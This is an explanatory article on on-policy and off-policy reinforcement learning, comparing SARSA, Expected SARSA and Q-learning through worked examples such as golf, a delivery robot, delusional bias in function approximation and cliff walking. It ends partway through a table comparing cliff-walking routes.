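# On-policy and off-policy value learning as assumptions about one's own future behaviour

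## Background: predicting reward when the later actions are your own

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, meaning any program or robot that makes decisions, improves by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and tries to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. Many standard methods use value learning, in which the agent estimates how much reward will follow each available action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. On-policy and off-policy learning form these estimates under different assumptions about the agent's later behaviour. SARSA, the best-known on-policy method, assumes that the agent will go on acting as it does now, including its random experiments. In Q-learning, the best-known off-policy method, the assumption is that the agent will make the best available choice at every later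 step.

Predicting an action's reward requires an assumption about the agent's own later actions, because an action rarely brings all its reward at once and the rest depends on what the agent does later. Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate this with a hole of golf in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. Each stroke gives a reward of −1, so the value of a position is minus the number of strokes still to come. The tee is worth −6 to a golfer who uses only a putter and needs six strokes, but −3 to one who picks the best club each time and needs two drives and a putt.

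The same is true of a single stroke. Suppose that after the opening drive, the golfer could finish the hole with either three putts or one more drive and one putt. The opening drive is then worth −3 if the golfer will drive again and −4 if the golfer will only putt. One cannot tell which value is right from the opening drive alone.

### States, rewards and policies

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state s (where the ball lies), takes an action a (a stroke with one of the clubs), receives a reward r (here −1) and arrives in a new state s′. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto count whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, which for a robot usually includes its own motors.

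The return is the total reward from some moment onwards. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, usually shrinks the later rewards in the sum:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives on the third step is multiplied by 0.81. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The golf example above doesn't need discounting, because a hole of golf ends.

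A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a specified policy afterwards. The policy must be specified because an agent's future rewards, as Sutton and Barto put it, "depend on what actions it will take", so Q(s,a) is undefined without a policy.

### Where the agent's own future enters the equation

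Any return equals its first reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Action values have the same recursive form, known as the Bellman equation after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s,a) = r + γ E[Q(s′,a′)]

Here r is the expected immediate reward, and E takes an average over two unknowns, the next state s′ and the next action a′. Writing the average out separates them:

Q(s,a) = r + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)

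The environment determines the probabilities p, and a learner can find out about them only by acting and observing what happens. The algorithm's designer must choose which policy supplies the probabilities π, so the agent's own future behaviour enters the calculation through a′. This choice affects later steps too, because Q(s′,a′) depends on the action after a′, and so on to the end of the task.

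*On-Policy Learning*, a textbook section on SARSA, illustrates how much this can matter with figures for a small artificial world. An agent in state s₀ can go right or up, and going up leads towards a state where a random move is very dangerous.

| Later behaviour | Value of going right | Value of going up |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | 19.48 | 23.28 |
| Random 10% of the time | 13.04 | 13.95 |
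| Random 20% of the time | 9.27 | 7.90 |

The world is the same in all three rows. An agent that will never act at random should go up. So should one that will act at random a tenth of the time, though the margin is much smaller. An agent that will act at random a fifth of the time should go right. The assumption about later behaviour can therefore change which action scores highest, as well as lowering all the scores.

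### Bootstrapping

A learner begins without the true action values and usually without p. One way to estimate an action's value is to take the action, continue to the end of the task, add up the rewards, and average these totals over many attempts. Methods that do this are called Monte Carlo methods. The raw totals reflect whatever the agent did after the action, including its mistakes.

Bootstrapping lets a learner update sooner, because it updates one value estimate from another instead of from a complete observed outcome. After a single step, the learner adds the reward it has just received to the discounted estimate for the next state and action, then moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum. A golfer learning this way could revise the estimated value of the opening drive before playing the second stroke.

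The drawback is that an estimate now replaces the actual outcome of the rest of the hole, and the table holds several estimates, one for each club. The algorithm has to specify which one to look up or how to average them, and SARSA and Q-learning do this differently.

### Why a learner must explore

The greedy action is the one with the highest current Q value. A learner that always took it could settle early on a mediocre action and never try a better one, so its estimate for the better action would stay wrong. In *Q-Learning* (1992), Watkins and Dayan proved that the Q-learning algorithm converges to the optimal action values with probability 1, but their theorem requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state.

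Christopher Watkins, who devised Q-learning, argues in *Turing Award 2025*, a page of reminiscences, that reinforcement learning supplies only half an algorithm and that the other half is the control of exploration. He gives the example of a half-trained learner on a grid of 500 by 500 cells. It makes random moves throughout, but its visits still cluster along what he calls "path habits", routes that are clearly not the best.

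The most common exploration method is ε-greedy, which takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and a uniformly random action with probability ε. The random draw can also pick the greedy action, so with four actions and ε = 0.1, the greedy action has probability 0.925 and each of the others has probability 0.025.

If the golfer in the golf example explores only on the second stroke, with two clubs and ε = 0.2, the driver (the greedy choice) has probability 0.9 and the putter 0.1. The opening drive is then worth −1 + 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−3) = −3.1. Without exploration it would be worth −3, so exploring adds 0.1 strokes on average.

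Whether we attribute that loss to the golfer or to the course is partly a matter of convention. In a proof about exploring policies, Sutton and Barto imagine a second environment with the same states and actions as the original. It carries out the agent's chosen action with probability 1 − ε and substitutes a random one with probability ε. The best that any policy can do in this second environment equals the best that can be done in the original by policies that give every action at least its ε-greedy minimum probability. An agent that must sometimes act at random can therefore do as well as, but no better than, an agent that fully controls its choices in a world that sometimes overrides them.

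### Behaviour policy and target policy

As Sutton and Barto describe it, the learner seeks action values that assume optimal behaviour later on, but it must explore by behaving non-optimally to find out which actions are optimal. Describing the solutions to this conflict requires distinguishing two policies. The behaviour policy produces the agent's actions during learning. The target policy is the one that the learned values assume the agent will follow from the next step on.

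In on-policy learning, the target policy, whose values are learned, is the same as the behaviour policy, which chooses the actions. Sutton and Barto call this a compromise because the learner learns values for a near-optimal policy that still explores. In off-policy learning, the two policies may differ. Typically the target policy is greedy and the behaviour policy is ε-greedy.

Off-policy learning is more general and lets an agent learn from actions it didn't choose, such as those of a human expert or an ordinary non-learning controller. But off-policy estimates often vary more and take longer to settle. *Off-policy methods with approximation*, a set of lecture slides, warns that if a learner replaces the table of values with a formula whose parameters it adjusts, and also bootstraps and learns off-policy, the parameters may grow without limit. Any two of these three features are safe together.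 The same slides classify the choice of off-policy targets as a problem "about the future".

Sutton and Barto's opening example, a program that learns noughts and crosses, illustrates both kinds of value. The program stores an estimate of its chance of winning from every board position. It usually moves to the position with the highest estimate, but occasionally makes a random move instead. After a greedy move, it shifts the earlier position's estimate towards the later one's, but it changes nothing after a random move. If the opponent is fixed and the adjustments shrink suitably over time, the estimates approach the program's chances of winning if it made no more random moves.

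Suppose now that the program also learned from its exploratory moves and never stopped making them. Its estimates would instead approach the chances of winning for a player who keeps exploring. Both sets of estimates are accurate, but the first describes a player who doesn't explore and the second describes one who does. Sutton and Barto ask, in an exercise, which set would lead to more wins for a program that continues to explore.

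### Origins of the two algorithms

Q-learning comes from Watkins's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). In 1987, while Watkins was working at Philips Research Labs, Richard Sutton gave him a paper on a program that learned to balance a pole. Watkins looked for a theory to explain why the program worked and found one in a 1962 book on dynamic programming, a family of methods for computing optimal policies when the whole decision process is known. He recalls in *Turing Award 2025* that he wondered whether a small animal living inside such a process, without knowing its structure, could learn an optimal policy one step at a time. His thesis sketched a proof that Q-learning would do so. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student, pointed out a gap in the sketch, and the two closed it in a joint 1992 paper.

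Rummery and Niranjan (1994) introduced the on-policy rule while testing several variants of Q-learning on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. They called it "Modified Connectionist Q-Learning" and found it more robust than the standard updates. Sutton renamed it Sarsa in 1996, after the state, action, reward, state, action sequence that each update uses.

### The meaning of "assumption"

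A tabular learner of either kind has no beliefs about itself. It consists of a table with one number for each state-action pair, a rule for updating the numbers and a rule for picking actions. Nothing in the table describes the agent's future actions. In their basic form, both algorithms are also model-free, meaning they do not represent how the environment will respond to an action.

An "assumption" here is what must be true of the agent's later behaviour for its values to be correct, whether or not the agent has thought about it. The value of −3 for the opening drive is correct for a golfer who will choose the best club at every later stroke, but one too high for the golfer who will only putt after the drive.

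Minimax, the classical method for two-player games, makes a similar assumption about someone else's behaviour. It scores a position by the worst outcome a perfect opponent could force from there. Sutton and Barto point out that a minimax player will never enter a position from which it could lose, even if the actual opponent blunders there every time. The scores are accurate only for some opponents, whether or not we credit the method with an opinion about the opponent.

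An assumption in this sense can be false while the algorithm works as its designer intended. For example, the values that Q-learning aims at correctly predict an agent's reward only once it has learned them and stopped exploring. *On-Policy Learning* therefore recommends SARSA for an agent that explores while it is out in the world, and says Q-learning may suit one that learns offline and then acts without exploring.

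## How the update rules assume different future behaviour

SARSA, Expected SARSA and Q-learning update their estimates with the same formula after each step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ × (value of the next state) − Q(s,a)]

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old entry in the table. This is the bootstrapping step from the previous section, with r + γ × (value of the next state) as the fresh estimate. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the old estimate moves towards the fresh one. With α = 0.1, it moves a tenth of the way.

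The three algorithms differ only in the value they give to the next state:

- SARSA uses Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the action that the agent has just picked as its next move.
- Expected SARSA uses Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′), the average over all possible next actions, weighted by the policy's probability for each.
- Q-learning uses maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′), the highest estimate for any next action.

### One transition through all three rules

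Suppose a delivery robot rolls along a corridor, receives a reward of 1 and arrives at a junction with four exits. The exits have estimated values of 10, 6, 2 and −18 in its table. The last exit leads down a loading ramp, where the robot tends to tip over. Let γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and the old estimate for rolling along the corridor be 5. The robot is ε-greedy with ε = 0.2, so it takes the best exit with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.05.

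| Rule | Value of the junction | Fresh estimate | New Q for the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Expected SARSA | 8 | 8.2 | 5.32 |
| SARSA, best exit drawn (85%) | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| SARSA, second exit drawn (5%) | 6 | 6.4 | 5.14 |
| SARSA, third exit drawn (5%) | 2 | 2.8 | 4.78 |
| SARSA, ramp drawn (5%) | −18 | −15.2 | 2.98 |

SARSA usually makes the same update as Q-learning. But about one time in twenty the robot samples the ramp as its next action, and the corridor's estimated value falls from 5 to 2.98 even though the corridor led to the same junction as always. The average of SARSA's four possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is 5.32, which equals Expected SARSA's result. The two rules therefore estimate the same values. Expected SARSA's updates are less noisy, but they require the policy's probabilities and more arithmetic at each step.

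A Q-learning robot may roll down the ramp while exploring. It will then revise its estimate for the ramp exit but not for the corridor, because the maximum at the junction is still 10.

For an ε-greedy policy, the average that Expected SARSA uses has a simple form:

(1 − ε) × max Q + ε × mean Q

At the junction, the mean of the four estimates is 0, so the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Exploration lowers the junction's value by ε × (max − mean), which is 2 here. The loss is small where the actions are about equally good and large where one is disastrous.

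### What SARSA learns if exploration never stops

A learner's estimates can settle only when its updates no longer change them on average. For SARSA with a fixed ε, this means that every entry in the table must satisfy

Q(s,a) = r + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [(1 − ε) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) + ε meanₐ′ Q(s′,a′)]

A table that satisfies this equation everywhere is a fixed point. There might be no such table, or several, because the greedy action that receives the extra probability depends on the table the learner is trying to find.

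Neither possibility can occur when γ is below 1. If the entries of two tables differ by at most d, then in any state their maxima differ by at most d, and so do their means. The mixture of maximum and mean therefore also differs by at most d. Averaging over next states can't increase the difference, and multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γd. An operation that always brings two inputs closer together by a fixed factor is called a contraction. With γ = 0.9, two tables that start 10 apart are at most 9 apart after one pass through the equation, 3.5 after ten passes and about 0.05 after fifty. Repeated passes therefore lead to the same table from any starting point. Two different fixed points can't exist, because a pass would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together.

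The argument depends on how the policy turns values into probabilities. Under ε-greedy, only the ranking of the actions matters. Boltzmann exploration gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βQ), which rises smoothly with the action's value. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, point out that a Boltzmann average can magnify differences. For two actions worth 2 and 0, with β = 1, the average is 1.76. If the better action's value rises by 1, the average rises by 1.10, to 2.86, because the action gains probability as well as value. The proof of a unique fixed point doesn't carry over to a Boltzmann policy.

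The unique fixed point for ε-greedy exploration also describes the best that an exploring agent can do. At the junction, a robot that must explore at ε = 0.2 can choose only which exit gets the probability of 0.85. If it favours the exit worth 10, the junction is worth 8. If it favours the exit worth 6, the junction is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8. The formula (1 − ε) max + ε mean therefore gives the maximum over the exploring robot's possible choices. The fixed-point equation is the optimality equation for the imaginary environment from the previous section, which sometimes replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one.

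Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) proved in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that SARSA converges to this fixed point for every policy that assigns fixed probabilities to ranks, for example 0.7 to the best action, 0.2 to the second best and 0.1 to the third. They treat each ranking of the actions as one action in a new decision process. The best ranking orders the actions from highest to lowest value, because any other order would give more probability to a worse action. SARSA's greedy ranking is therefore optimal in the new process.

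### What Q-learning learns

The corresponding equation for Q-learning contains only the maximum:

Q*(s,a) = r + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′,a′)

The exploration rate doesn't appear in Q-learning's equation. By the same contraction argument, this equation also has a single solution, which gives the optimal action values. Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning reaches these values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The robot could pick exits uniformly at random throughout training and still learn what each exit is worth to a robot that always chooses well.

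In the small artificial world from *On-Policy Learning*, Q-learning therefore learns the values of always acting optimally, whatever its exploration rate, while SARSA learns the values of continuing to explore at its own rate.

An agent that continues to explore may do worse by relying on the optimal values than on SARSA's. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, left and right, with γ = 0.9. In a state called y, an agent that never explores should go right, which is worth 75.8 against 74.9 for left. An agent that explores half the time should go left, which is worth 58.8 against 58.6 for right. The best action differs because the exploring agent sometimes goes right in another state, z, which greatly lowers the return and which an agent that never explores would never do. The losses here are small, but Singh and colleagues note that they can be larger in other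 environments.

George John had identified the problem six years earlier in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal* (1994), a one-page paper on Q-learning with exploration. The "best move" has the highest value for an agent that will play perfectly afterwards, but it may not be optimal for an agent that will keep making random moves. Singh and colleagues cite John for this interaction between exploration and optimal action, and describe a robot that must explore a dangerous environment throughout its existence. An on-policy learner in that position takes the harm from exploring into account and tends to avoid the places where exploring is most dangerous.

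### How the step size must shrink

These convergence results need a suitable sequence of step sizes as well as endless visits. For each state-action pair, the step sizes must satisfy two conditions:

Σ α = ∞ and Σ α² < ∞

The sum of the step sizes must be infinite so that the learner can correct a bad starting estimate, however large the error. The sum of their squares must be finite so that the noise from individual rewards and moves eventually averages out. Setting α = 1/n on the nth update of a pair meets both conditions, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while the sum of the squares approaches about 1.64. A step size of 1/n² shrinks too fast, so the estimate may stall before it reaches the right value. A constant step size of 0.1 never shrinks, so the estimates keep fluctuating. For SARSA, every unlucky draw of the ramp would keep lowering the corridor's estimate noticeably.

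Singh and colleagues concede that shrinking the step size is "somewhat self-contradictory" for an agent that explores forever. Such an agent keeps making random moves that reduce its reward after its step size has become too small for it to learn from them. A constant step size would let it respond to changes in the environment, but then the theorem no longer applies.

### Why the answers merge when exploration fades

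If the exploration rate falls to zero slowly enough, SARSA converges to the same optimal values as Q-learning. Singh and colleagues prove this by comparing the next-state values that the two rules use:

Q(s′,a′) = max Q(s′,b) + [Q(s′,a′) − max Q(s′,b)]

The left side is SARSA's next-state value. The first term on the right is Q-learning's, with b ranging over the available actions, and the square bracket is the difference in value between the action the agent drew and the best one. The bracket is zero for a greedy action and negative for a worse one. On average it equals −ε × (max − mean), which at the junction is −2 when ε = 0.2 and −0.1 when ε = 0.01. As ε approaches zero, so does this average, and SARSA amounts to Q-learning with an error that shrinks towards zero.

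The proof also has to show that the estimates can't grow without limit as ε shrinks, since a tiny ε times a huge gap might not be small. Singh and colleagues compare SARSA with two other learners that update the same state-action pairs in the same order. One always uses the highest next value, as Q-learning does, and the other always uses the lowest. Both converge, and SARSA's estimates stay between theirs.

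However, exploration must not fade too fast, or the agent might abandon a good action after a few unlucky tries. Singh and colleagues call a policy GLIE ("greedy in the limit with infinite exploration") if it tries every action infinitely often in every state that it keeps visiting, but becomes greedy in the limit. One example is ε-greedy with ε = c/n, where n counts the visits to the current state and c is between 0 and 1. The exploration rate falls towards zero, but its sum over all visits is infinite, so the agent never stops trying every action.

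"Infinitely often" can still mean very rarely. With c = 0.5, an agent that has visited a state a million times has made only about seven random moves there. If someone fitted a railing to the loading ramp after those million visits, the robot might take an extremely long time to find out. Singh and colleagues recognise that an agent whose exploration fades can end up behaving optimally but adapts more and more slowly, while one that keeps exploring stays adaptable but never behaves quite optimally.

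Q-learning also benefits from fading exploration. Its values converge to the optimal ones whether or not exploration fades, but an agent that explores at a constant rate keeps taking some suboptimal actions. Under a GLIE policy, the agent's behaviour also becomes optimal.

Singh and colleagues proved convergence only for learners that store a separate value for every state-action pair and look one step ahead. They believed these were the first convergence proofs for any on-policy algorithm.

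### The target policy determines the assumption

So far, the on-policy learner has assumed that it will keep exploring, and the off-policy learner that it will act optimally. The labels don't imply these assumptions, because neither specifies the target policy. The table below pairs several update rules with several ways of behaving at the robot's junction from earlier, where the exits are worth 10, 6, 2 and −18.

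| Rule | Behaviour during learning | Value of the junction | Later behaviour assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA | ε-greedy, ε = 0.2 | 8 on average | Explores at ε = 0.2 |
| SARSA | Uniformly random | 0 on average | Moves at random for good |
| SARSA | Greedy | 10 | Takes the greedy action |
| Expected SARSA with an ε-greedy target, ε = 0.2 | Uniformly random | 8 | Explores at ε = 0.2 |
| Q-learning | Uniformly random | 10 | Takes the greedy action |

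SARSA appears three times, each with a different assumption, because its target policy changes with its behaviour. If the behaviour is greedy, SARSA and Q-learning make identical updates. Singh and colleagues remark that the on-policy/off-policy distinction loses its meaning without explicit exploration. They add that several successful programs of the 1990s used no explicit exploration, including the strongest backgammon program of its time, although a purely greedy learner has no general guarantee of finding the optimal policy.

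The fourth row shows an off-policy learner with an exploring target. The robot wanders at random, but each update averages over an ε-greedy policy that the robot isn't following. It learns the same values as a SARSA robot that explores at ε = 0.2. A designer who expects the finished robot to explore 5% of the time could set the target to ε = 0.05, which makes the junction worth 9.5, and still let the robot explore much more during training.

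In 1996, Littman and Szepesvári replaced the maximum in Q-learning with a general operation that summarises the values of the available actions. They proved that the resulting learner converges as long as the operation never magnifies differences between values, the rewards have finite variance, the step sizes satisfy the usual conditions, and the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair. The agent's behaviour matters only for this last condition. Suitable operations include the plain maximum, the average under a fixed policy, and the best average that a restricted set of policies can achieve. They call the last case "exploration-sensitive", and it includes the ε-greedy mixture of maximum and mean.

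The list also covers two-player games with alternating turns, where the operation is the maximum when the learner moves and the minimum when the opponent moves, as in minimax.

### When no single policy can make the assumed choices

A Q-learning agent with a full table can eventually behave as its values assume, because each state has its own entries and the agent can take the greedy action in every state once it stops exploring. Large problems have too many states for a table, so the agent computes its estimates from a limited number of adjustable weights, using a simple formula or a neural network. Because many states share the same weights, an update in one state can change the greedy action in another, and some combinations of greedy actions may be impossible under any setting of the weights.

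Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, showed that Q-learning ignores limits on which policies its weights can represent. It takes the maximum over next actions separately in each state, so one update may assume that the agent will advance in state A and another that it will advance in state B, even when no setting of the weights produces a policy that does both. Lu and colleagues call this error delusional bias, and it would arise even if rewards were noiseless. It differs from Q-learning's better-known tendency to overestimate values, which happens because the maximum favours estimates that are too high by chance.

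Their smallest example has four states in a row, s₁ to s₄. The agent starts in s₁ and can either advance or leave:

- Advancing moves the agent to the next state. From s₄ it ends the episode with a reward of 2.
- Leaving ends the episode with no reward, except in s₁. There it pays 0.3 and carries a 10% chance of jumping to s₄ instead of ending.

The example uses no discounting. An unrestricted agent would advance all the way and collect 2. The learner, however, has only two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, which produce all eight of its estimates:

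| State | Estimate for leaving | Estimate for advancing |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | θ₂ | 0.8θ₁ |
| s₂ | 0 | 0.8θ₁ |
| s₃ | 0 | −θ₁ |
| s₄ | θ₂ | −θ₁ |

A greedy agent advances in s₂ only if θ₁ is positive, and in s₃ only if θ₁ is negative. It can't do both, so it can never reach s₄ and earn the reward of 2 by advancing from s₁. The best available policy is to leave from s₁ and advance if the agent lands in s₄, which is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average. The weights θ₁ = −2 and θ₂ = 0.5 produce this policy.

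Q-learning doesn't find it. Lu and colleagues set the exploration rate so that both actions were equally likely in every state, and the weights settled at about θ₁ = −0.235 and θ₂ = 0.279, which give a policy worth only 0.3. With these weights, the agent correctly leaves from s₁. But in s₄ it estimates 0.279 for leaving and 0.235 for advancing, so it leaves and misses the reward of 2.

The cause is a conflict over θ₁. The reward in s₄ pushes θ₁ down, since a lower θ₁ raises the estimates for advancing in both s₃ and s₄. Q-learning then updates the estimate for advancing in s₂, which is 0.8θ₁. It assumes that the agent will advance again in s₃, so it pushes θ₁ back up to raise the s₂ estimate. But a higher θ₁ lowers the estimate for advancing in s₃, on which the update was based. θ₁ ends up near zero, which also makes the estimate for advancing in s₄ worse because it depends on the same weight.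 Lu and colleagues show that Q-learning finds the best available policy if it skips the inconsistent updates. The two weights could therefore represent that policy, and Q-learning missed it because of the future it assumed.

The order of the updates can make the error more extreme. If the learner trains first on experience from s₄, then from s₃, s₂ and s₁, it assigns a value of 2 to advancing in s₁. That is the reward for a sequence of choices it can't make.

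In another of their examples, a learner with γ = 0 ends up with a better policy than one with γ = 1, even when the policies are compared by total undiscounted reward. Setting γ = 0 removes the next-state value from the update, so the learner makes no assumption about its later choices and therefore avoids assuming something impossible.

A larger network doesn't remove the problem in principle, because any approximator of fixed, finite capacity rules out some combinations of choices. How much this matters in a task depends on whether good behaviour needs one of those combinations. The four-state example was built so that it does.

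### Keeping track of which choices belong together

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose storing several values for each state-action pair, each with a record, called an information set, of the later choices it depends on. In the four-state example, the learner can value advancing in s₂ at 2, on condition that it also advances in s₃ and s₄. Advancing in s₃ requires θ₁ to be negative. When the learner passes this value back to s₁, it must add the condition that it advances in s₂, which requires θ₁ to be positive. No weights satisfy both conditions, so the learner discards the value. It keeps the value of 0.5 for leaving from s₁, which depends only on advancing in s₄.

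The method keeps alternative actions open during the updates instead of taking a maximum, because an action that looks best in one state may rule out something more valuable elsewhere. Only at the end does it pick the highest consistent value at the starting state. Lu and colleagues prove that this finds the best policy the approximator can express. Their proof assumes that values are stored in a table, that policies are limited to a restricted set, and that a procedure can check whether a set of choices is consistent. In the four-state example, a version of the method that also approximates the values recovers weights of about −2 and 0.5.

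They also tested it on small grids with rewards of 1, 2 and 10 in three of the corners. The learners computed their estimates from only four or five random features. Standard methods produced policies with zero value in nine of ten trials on the 4 × 4 grid and in all ten on the 5 × 5 grid. The new method's policies came close to the best possible value. These results show that the standard methods can fail completely, but random features are an unusually harsh test, so the failure rates may not be typical.

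The main obstacle to using the method on larger problems is the amount of computation it needs. For estimates that are weighted sums of features, checking consistency means solving a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can do quickly. For neural networks, the check is intractable in general, and the number of information sets also grows with the size of the problem.

*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) gives up the guarantee in order to work with large networks. Its learner records which next action each earlier update assumed, and adds a penalty whenever its current estimates rank another action higher. If an earlier update assumed an action now worth 6, and the alternatives are worth 8 and 5, the penalty is 2. Training minimises this penalty together with the usual error, so the learner can depart from an earlier assumption if keeping it would reduce accuracy too much. The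 full system also trains several networks with different assumptions and searches among them, so that a bad early choice doesn't decide the outcome.

Su and colleagues report improvements over Q-learning, some of them large, on a range of Atari games, and the penalty helped even without the search. They conclude that delusional bias occurs in practical applications. The evidence is indirect because the penalty also acts as a regulariser, a term that constrains how the network fits its data, which may explain some of the improvement.

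*Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making* (2020) addresses the mismatch by changing how the agent derives its policy from its value estimates. It cites delusional bias and the abruptness of ε-greedy as reasons, since ε-greedy can switch its preferred action after a tiny change in the estimates. The new method is meant to make behaviour change smoothly with the estimates and approach the optimum as they improve.

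SARSA is less prone to this error. Its update uses the next action chosen by the agent's current policy, so the current weights can always express the choices it assumes. But the weights change during learning, and an earlier update may still depend on a choice the agent no longer makes.

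## Cliff walking, worked through with numbers

Cliff walking is a small grid task that textbooks use to compare SARSA with Q-learning. The agent must cross from one side of the grid to the other, and the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. *On-Policy Learning* describes a similar danger in a home, where a robot's best route passes near the top of a flight of stairs. The cliff-walking grid has several dozen states, so it helps to begin with a problem small enough to solve completely by hand.

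### The ledge example

An agent chooses between a safe detour with a reward of 8 and a ledge that takes three steps to cross, with a reward of 10 at the far end. At each step on the ledge, it can step forward or step off. Stepping off gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. Rewards are not discounted.

The agent is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1. Half of its random draws happen to pick forward, the greedy action, so it steps off with probability 0.05 on each step. SARSA's values follow by working backwards from the end of the ledge:

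- The third position is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.
- The second is worth 0.95 × 4.5 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.725.
- The first is worth 0.95 × (−0.725) − 0.05 × 100 = −5.69.

The same answer comes from a single formula, because the agent crosses safely with probability 0.95³, or about 86%:

10 × 0.95³ − 100 × (1 − 0.95³) ≈ −5.7

At the fork, SARSA compares −5.7 with 8 and takes the detour. Q-learning uses the better action's value at every position, so all three positions are worth 10 and it takes the ledge.

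SARSA's preference depends on how much the agent explores:

| ε | Chance of falling from the ledge | SARSA's value for the ledge | SARSA's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | Ledge |
| 0.01 | 1.5% | 8.4 | Ledge |
| 0.02 | 3.0% | 6.7 | Detour |
| 0.05 | 7.3% | 2.0 | Detour |
| 0.1 | 14.3% | −5.7 | Detour |

The two branches are equally good when 110 × (1 − ε/2)³ − 100 = 8, which gives an ε of about 0.012. An agent that makes a random move just over once in a hundred steps should therefore avoid the ledge. At ε = 0.1, SARSA would choose the ledge only if the penalty for falling were less than about 4.

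### What the two choices earn

The values above are predictions. What each agent actually earns also depends on exploration at the fork, where it takes the branch it doesn't prefer 5% of the time. The Q-learning agent therefore earns 0.95 × (−5.69) + 0.05 × 8 ≈ −5.0 per episode, and the SARSA agent earns 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × (−5.69) ≈ 7.3.

| Average return per episode | Still exploring at ε = 0.1 | Exploration switched off |
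|---|---|---|
| Q-learning's choice (ledge) | −5.0 | 10 |
| SARSA's choice (detour) | 7.3 | 8 |

Each agent outperforms the other when its assumption about its later behaviour is true. Choosing the ledge while still exploring loses 12.3 in reward per episode, but keeping to the detour after exploration has stopped loses only 2. If a designer trains with exploration and then switches it off, Q-learning therefore comes out ahead in total reward only after about six episodes of use for every episode of training. If falls during training don't matter, as in a simulator, Q-learning is ahead from the first episode of use.

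The 8 in the bottom right cell is also hard to improve by further learning. If the designer switches exploration off abruptly, the SARSA agent takes the detour every time, so it gets no new experience of the ledge and its estimate of −5.7 never changes. Reducing ε gradually lets the agent revise that estimate, but slowly, because by the time ε has fallen to 0.012 the agent tries the ledge only about once in 160 episodes.

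### The textbook grid

Sutton and Barto's version, Example 6.6 in their book, is a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right. The ten cells between those corners are the cliff. Every ordinary move gives a reward of −1. A move into the cliff gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal, so it can include several falls. There is no discounting, and both learners explore at ε = 0.1.

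Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, which goes up one cell, along the cliff edge and down again in 13 moves. SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. In the book's drawing, this route follows the top row and takes 17 moves.

During learning, SARSA nonetheless collects more reward. Its curve in the book levels off at about −25 per episode, and Q-learning's at about −50, both estimated from the graph. Lecture slides from McGill University (2026) reproduce an earlier version of the figure, which, according to its caption, shows smoothed curves from a single run.

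A rough calculation, which is not in the book, shows that a return of about −50 is to be expected. With four actions and ε = 0.1, each non-greedy action has probability 0.025. On the edge route, one wrong move takes the agent over the cliff from eleven cells: the ten above the cliff and the starting cell, where the wrong move is to the right. The chance of getting past all eleven is 0.975¹¹, or about 0.76. Because the agent returns to the start after each fall, it falls about 0.24/0.76 ≈ 0.32 times per episode, which lowers the return by about 32. Harmless slips increase the 13 moves to about 14, and crossings that end in a fall add about 2 more. The total is about −48.

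The estimate is slightly off because a random move upwards takes the agent away from the edge for a while. From the middle row, going right and going down are equally good for an agent that will make no more mistakes, so Q-learning's values don't determine which it chooses. Solving the value equations cell by cell gives about −46 if the agent stays in the higher row after such a slip, and about −52 if it heads straight back to the edge.

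The chance that the agent makes 13 greedy moves in a row is 0.925¹³, so about 36% of Q-learning's episodes earn the best possible return of −13. In *SARSA vs. Q-Learning*, Zhihan (2020) similarly found that only Q-learning ever achieved the best possible return on a grid of 5 rows and 15 columns, although SARSA did better on average most of the time.

### Whether the top row is the best route for an exploring agent

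SARSA's fixed point describes the best that an exploring agent can do, as the previous section explained, but the route in the book's drawing may not be that optimum. The agent could also use the middle row, which takes 15 moves and leaves one row of cells between it and the cliff. Falling from there takes two bad moves, such as two consecutive slips down.

The book doesn't compare these routes, but the value equations are enough to compare them. The figures below assume that the agent makes the best available choice after any slip, except on the edge route, where it follows Q-learning's values.

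| Route | Return with no exploration | Average return at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −13 | −46 to −52 |
| Middle row | −15 | −20.7 |
| Top row | −17 | −21.6 |

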